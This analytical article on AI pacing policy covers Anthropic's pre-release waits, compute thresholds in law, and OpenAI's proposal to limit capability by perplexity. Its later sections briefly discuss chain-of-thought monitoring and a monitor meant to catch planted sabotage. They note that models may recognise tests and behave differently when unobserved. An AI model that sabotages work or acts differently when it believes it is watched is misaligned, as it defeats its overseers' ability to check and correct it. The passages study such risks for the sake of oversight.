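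Outsiders also cannot directly check that Anthropic waited. Filing a hash would prove that a checkpoint existed by a certain date, but not that staff did not use it afterwards. An auditor would need records of who used which checkpoint and for what. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could check such records if they really have the same access as employees.

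### How much time a wait would gain

Forecasters who modelled these waits expect them to have a modest effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay to two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

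| Wait | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The delays to the later milestones are longer than the wait, probably because each generation of models helps to build the next. They are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. At Anthropic's rate of 29 index points a year, a model 14 days behind is about 1 point worse, and one 90 days behind about 7 points. The agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, since both come from the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also calls his estimates highly uncertain, and he generously assumed that the wait would apply to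 every small improvement.

Anthropic's other step, the delay of at least six weeks before its next pre-training run, has even less effect in his model. It postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's research continues, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company may lose much of its lead in six weeks without the whole field slowing down.

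Gould and Bostock object that the waiting periods wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk, which is a strong argument against relying on them to slow AI progress. A wait can still be worthwhile if testers use the time well, but 14 days is short for testing. It includes 10 working days, half of what the EU code considers appropriate for most tests. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow a full round of tests and some repairs. Anna Wang expects that the period may have to grow as models improve, because problems with long tasks, memory and large groups of cooperating agents take longer to find.

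## OpenAI's perplexity curve and the proposal for common limits

Waiting periods delay the use of a new model but don't limit how capable it can be. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed capability limits for all leading developers, with perplexity as the main measure. Perplexity changes gradually, so someone has to choose the value at which to set a limit. Lawmakers had already made such a choice for another continuous quantity, the computation used to train a model.

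### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that its model doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission can put a model below the threshold in the same category.

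California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning too. A developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. One with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Under all three laws, crossing the threshold brings duties but doesn't by itself stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

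The great advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows before a run starts roughly how many operations it will take. Nobody has to test anything, so weak elicitation can't hide a crossing. But the ability behind the number drifts. European legislators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023. If the computation needed for a fixed ability halves every eight months, then three years later a developer could match a model that had been exactly at the threshold with only

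10^25 / 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10^23 operations

That is less than a twentieth of the threshold, and most published estimates of algorithmic progress would make it smaller still.

A fixed threshold won't serve its purpose for long, but whether it should rise or fall depends on what that purpose is. If it is meant to identify the developers at the frontier, it should rise, because the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, a rate that takes them from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. If it is meant to catch models with a particular dangerous ability, it should fall as algorithms improve.

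In its own proposal for federal law, from June 2026, Anthropic tries to deal with both problems. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the law would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The government would review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with capability thresholds, since dangerous models will probably need less computation over time. The financial conditions would exempt small companies, even one that had trained a dangerous model cheaply.

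Perplexity avoids part of the drift because it falls when a better algorithm lets a developer train a better predictor with the same number of operations. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called perplexity much better than compute alone because a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

### The published values

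Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for perplexity on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, along with a chart of the company's own results since GPT-3.5. His figures are log-perplexities, and the logarithm of the perplexity is simply the loss L. Turning the loss formula around gives

typical probability of the correct token = e^(−L)

The typical probability here is a geometric mean, so a few very bad guesses lower it a lot. The formula assumes natural logarithms, which are standard for a training loss. With base-2 logarithms, which some researchers use, the same values would mean higher probabilities.

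| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability (natural logarithm) | Typical probability (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 53% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | 59% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | about 62% |

The gain from 40% to 47% between GPT-4 and a model that does original mathematics is larger than it sounds, because it applies to every token and compounds. Lowering the loss by 0.15 per token makes a correct 100-token passage e^15, or about 3.3 million, times as probable.

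The gain is probably also uneven across tokens. Most tokens in computer code are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or the rest of a name that has already appeared. If four tokens in five were practically certain and the fifth accounted for all of the loss, the probability that the model typically assigns to those hard tokens would double, from about 1.1% at a log-perplexity of 0.91 to 2.2% at 0.76.

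Measured this way, the range where Pachocki expects new abilities is about as far below the mathematics model as GPT-4 was below GPT-3.5.

### Abilities that nobody had placed on the curve

Pachocki describes pre-training as training a compressor. A model that predicts text well can be used to store it in less space, because easily predicted tokens take very little data to record. In his simplified account, pre-training creates latent abilities that developers then draw out with prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

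He argues that one falling number therefore accounts for a long series of new abilities. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples. GPT-3.5, with a log-perplexity of 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models gained what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, makes the same point as an objection: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

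Pachocki claims that the curve predicts that new abilities will appear, but not which ones. The evidence is suggestive but thin. He matched abilities to values after the abilities had appeared, and only a few of his examples have a value on this scale. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have none, because OpenAI considers the prediction of code a poor guide to what those two models could do. Du and colleagues found that some exam scores start to rise only when loss falls below 2.2. This supports the general idea, though their models were far smaller and their threshold applies to different text.

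OpenAI had tested its models on unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year. When it switched to the model at 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027, with a sudden run of major improvements to pre-training. He doubts that progress on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

Some of that suddenness probably comes from how OpenAI sampled and scored its models. It compared one model with its replacement, so any gradual improvement between the two showed up all at once. A nearly correct proof also doesn't count as solving an open problem. Both points weaken the inference that mathematical ability leapt at 0.76 in particular, and so weaken the case for expecting a leap between 0.68 and 0.70. They don't make the results less important, since the problems were still solved. AI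 research also differs from mathematics because researchers have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works. Pachocki acknowledges this but replies that the field has often missed simple insights for years.

### One company's code and two tokenizers

Mint points out that perplexity is only comparable between models that predict the same text, divided into tokens in the same way. OpenAI measured its models on held-out parts of its internal codebase. Pachocki chose this text because the company relies on it most to judge its pre-training. Another advantage is that competitors can't have trained on it, but they also can't measure their own models on it, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the figures.

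A result on code may also be weak evidence about ability in other fields. A model could get better at predicting OpenAI's programs because its developers put more code in its training data, without getting any better at biology. If the test set includes code that OpenAI's own models wrote, that code might be unusually easy for later models from the same family to predict.

OpenAI has also changed how its models divide text, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o used one with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict.

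Suppose the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the test code. A model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would then have a log-perplexity of

0.91 / 0.95 ≈ 0.96

The increase of 0.05 is more than half the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though the model is no worse. Without a correction, the newer models in the chart would look weaker relative to GPT-4 than they are. Developers can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

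The curve is nearly flat for a long time and then drops steeply in 2026. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small test set doesn't seem enough to explain the drop. If the chosen files happen to be easy or hard, they are so for every model, so the error mostly shifts the whole curve without changing its shape. A change in the training data in 2026 that favoured this kind of code would explain the drop better, and outsiders can't rule it out.

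OpenAI attributes the steep drop mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

### How far away is the floor?

Even a perfect predictor couldn't reach a loss of zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. A programmer might call a variable "total" or "sum", and nothing earlier in the file determines which. This remaining loss is the floor, and OpenAI doesn't know its value for this text. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, while smaller improvements in perplexity bring larger gains in intelligence.

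The location of the floor makes a big difference to how near the next range of abilities is. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with effective compute C as

L = floor + a · C^(−0.15)

where a is a constant. The exponent of 0.15 is only an illustration, but it is in the range that scaling studies have found. The table shows how much more effective compute each step would then take.

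| Assumed floor | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the mathematics model | Mathematics model to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 21-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.6 | 4.6-fold | 82-fold | 46-fold |

At the published growth rates of 3.5 to 8 doublings a year, a developer would take between six weeks and 19 months to get from 0.76 to 0.69. OpenAI may have already made part of that reduction, since its chart includes an internal model with a lower perplexity than GPT-6.2.

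The first row is surely wrong, because it assumes that text is perfectly predictable. It also implies that GPT-4 had less than twice the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which is hard to believe. But we can't tell from the data whether 0.5 or 0.6 is closer to the true value, and a limit 8-fold away would require very different preparations from one 46-fold away. A developer could narrow this down by training a series of small models on the same data and fitting the curve to their losses, as OpenAI presumably does internally.

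### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 at the same level

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 scores 28 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about two years of progress at the index's recent pace. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

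GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have about the same perplexity, so a perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4.5 in early 2025 would have allowed GPT-5.5 as well. This comparison is more worrying for anyone who wants to regulate by perplexity, because GPT-5.5 took over AISI's simulated company network in two or three of ten attempts and OpenAI rated it High for cyber capability.

Pachocki lists the fact that perplexity doesn't capture the effects of post-training among the weaknesses of his measure. His account of latent abilities suggests a partial answer. If GPT-4's pre-training had already created most of GPT-5.2's abilities, then perplexity measured GPT-4's potential correctly in 2023, and developers took nearly three years to realize it. Low perplexity would then be an early warning of abilities that developers have yet to draw out.

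It isn't clear how much of the gain was latent in the base model, though. With enough reinforcement learning, a model could well acquire skills that no amount of prompting would have found in the base model. If it does, perplexity doesn't even set an upper limit on capability. Either way, a developer that looked only at perplexity would have seen almost no change while its models went from writing short programs to breaking into networks. OpenAI proposes to combine perplexity with other measurements, and the two pairs of models show that those other measurements would have to detect much of the gain in capability.

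### The November proposals

Pachocki asks developers to agree on a first limit, expressed in perplexity and other measures they can all track, and on what they must achieve before going beyond it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having one model read another's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects existing alignment checks to work less well as models improve, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

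On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman turned this into a broader plan in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable AI can become relative to people, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. They say the criteria for the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would also keep cautious companies from falling behind, and they mention that OpenAI's own pause in September hurt its competitive position.

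They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but it is an odd choice for a limit defined relative to people. Even language models that are worse than people at most kinds of work already predict text much better than people do. The perplexity scale has no human level to compare with, so other tests would have to supply that comparison.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the two executives didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman himself called the plan a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI had received similar criticism in June, when the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of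 Frontier AI* (2026) found that the company's plan for regulation specified federal pre-emption of state laws much more fully than measurement methods, threshold definitions or the institutions that would do the assessing. The November proposals do better on measurement, since they name a metric and come with data, but they don't create an assessor.

Amodei published his own proposal on the same day. His fifth principle for legislation would let an authority block the training or deployment of a model that has reached a certain capability level without matching safety and security measures, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He also wants risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, which is earlier than most existing rules apply. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed.

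OpenAI and Anthropic agree that safeguards should come before further progress, but differ on how to measure progress and who should enforce the limit. A regulator could enforce Amodei's thresholds against a company that never agreed to them, while OpenAI's common limits depend at first on voluntary commitment. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations but hasn't named a specific measure, so OpenAI's plan is further along in that respect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes most of the principles he discusses but doubts that risk reports and audits would have much force, because a company could follow their wording but not their spirit. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and has another for its own use.

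Researchers outside OpenAI mostly welcomed the data. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own curves. He argued that the values needn't be comparable between companies at first, since even the trend across one company's models is informative. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic already contains such figures, though he has no inside knowledge.

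The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) described the idea as a proposal from one company and found no sign in the early reporting that any other developer had agreed to it. Competition law may be one reason for caution. In September, Amodei said that companies couldn't coordinate on pace without an antitrust exemption from the US government. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports Altman's reply that companies needn't wait for an exemption to start earning trust. OpenAI had itself asked lawmakers, though, whether a coordinated pause would be legal. A company can publish a curve alone, but an agreement among competitors not to build better products beyond a certain point is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

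In June, shortly before their planned stock-market listings, OpenAI and Anthropic both raised the idea of slowing down. Gary Marcus told Daily Sabah (*OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*) that this came across as marketing. OpenAI's perplexity data are harder to dismiss as marketing because they give competitors useful information.

### What a limit can do when nobody knows what lies behind it

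A capability threshold concerns a known danger, so a developer can prepare for it. For example, to keep a model from helping someone make biological weapons, the developer can train classifiers on dangerous requests and ask specialists to test them. A limit at a log-perplexity of 0.70 concerns whatever comes next. Pachocki says he doesn't know what that will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for it today.

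Such a limit can't guarantee that developers will reach it before a dangerous ability appears. If the ability is equally likely to begin anywhere between 0.76 and 0.66, there is a 60% chance that it appears before developers reach a single limit at 0.70. Even if it begins later, they will encounter it as soon as they have satisfied the conditions and continued past the limit.

A series of limits is more useful, because it works like the evaluation intervals in the companies' safety policies. If developers had to stop for thorough tests each time the loss fell by 0.02, no model's loss could fall further than that below the loss of the last model that anyone had examined carefully. Developers could apply the rule during a training run, because they can measure any checkpoint's loss within minutes, whereas many tests of dangerous abilities work badly on a half-trained model.

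The steps in perplexity between tests would need to shrink over time. If the floor is at 0.6 and the illustrative formula holds, going from 0.76 to 0.74 takes about 2.4 times as much effective compute, while going from 0.70 to 0.68 takes about 4.4 times as much. Equal steps would allow effective compute to grow more and more between tests, at the stage when Pachocki expects each small gain to matter most.

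Developers have spent years trying to lower their perplexity, but a limit would also give a company close to it a reason to keep its measured perplexity high. The company could use a tokenizer with longer tokens or measure perplexity on text unlike its training data. It could also stop pre-training at 0.71 and put all its remaining computation into reinforcement learning, where OpenAI's models gained 28 index points with hardly any change in perplexity. To prevent companies from manipulating the measurement, an independent assessor would have to choose the text, keep it secret and measure the loss per character. Addressing the shift to reinforcement learning would require a separate limit on what the finished model can do, which is closer to Amodei's proposal. But his capability thresholds cover only dangers that somebody has thought of and can test for.

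The conditions for passing a limit on perplexity must be general, because nobody can build a specific defence against an unknown ability. Secure storage of the weights, restricted early access and reliable monitoring would help against many different dangers, so it makes sense that Altman and Brockman chose monitorability for the first threshold. But developers would still have to agree on how good monitoring must be. They could require, for example, that a monitor catch 99% of the sabotage attempts that testers plant. That test would cover only the kinds of sabotage the testers had thought of, and a model that recognised the planted attempts as a test might behave differently the rest of the time.
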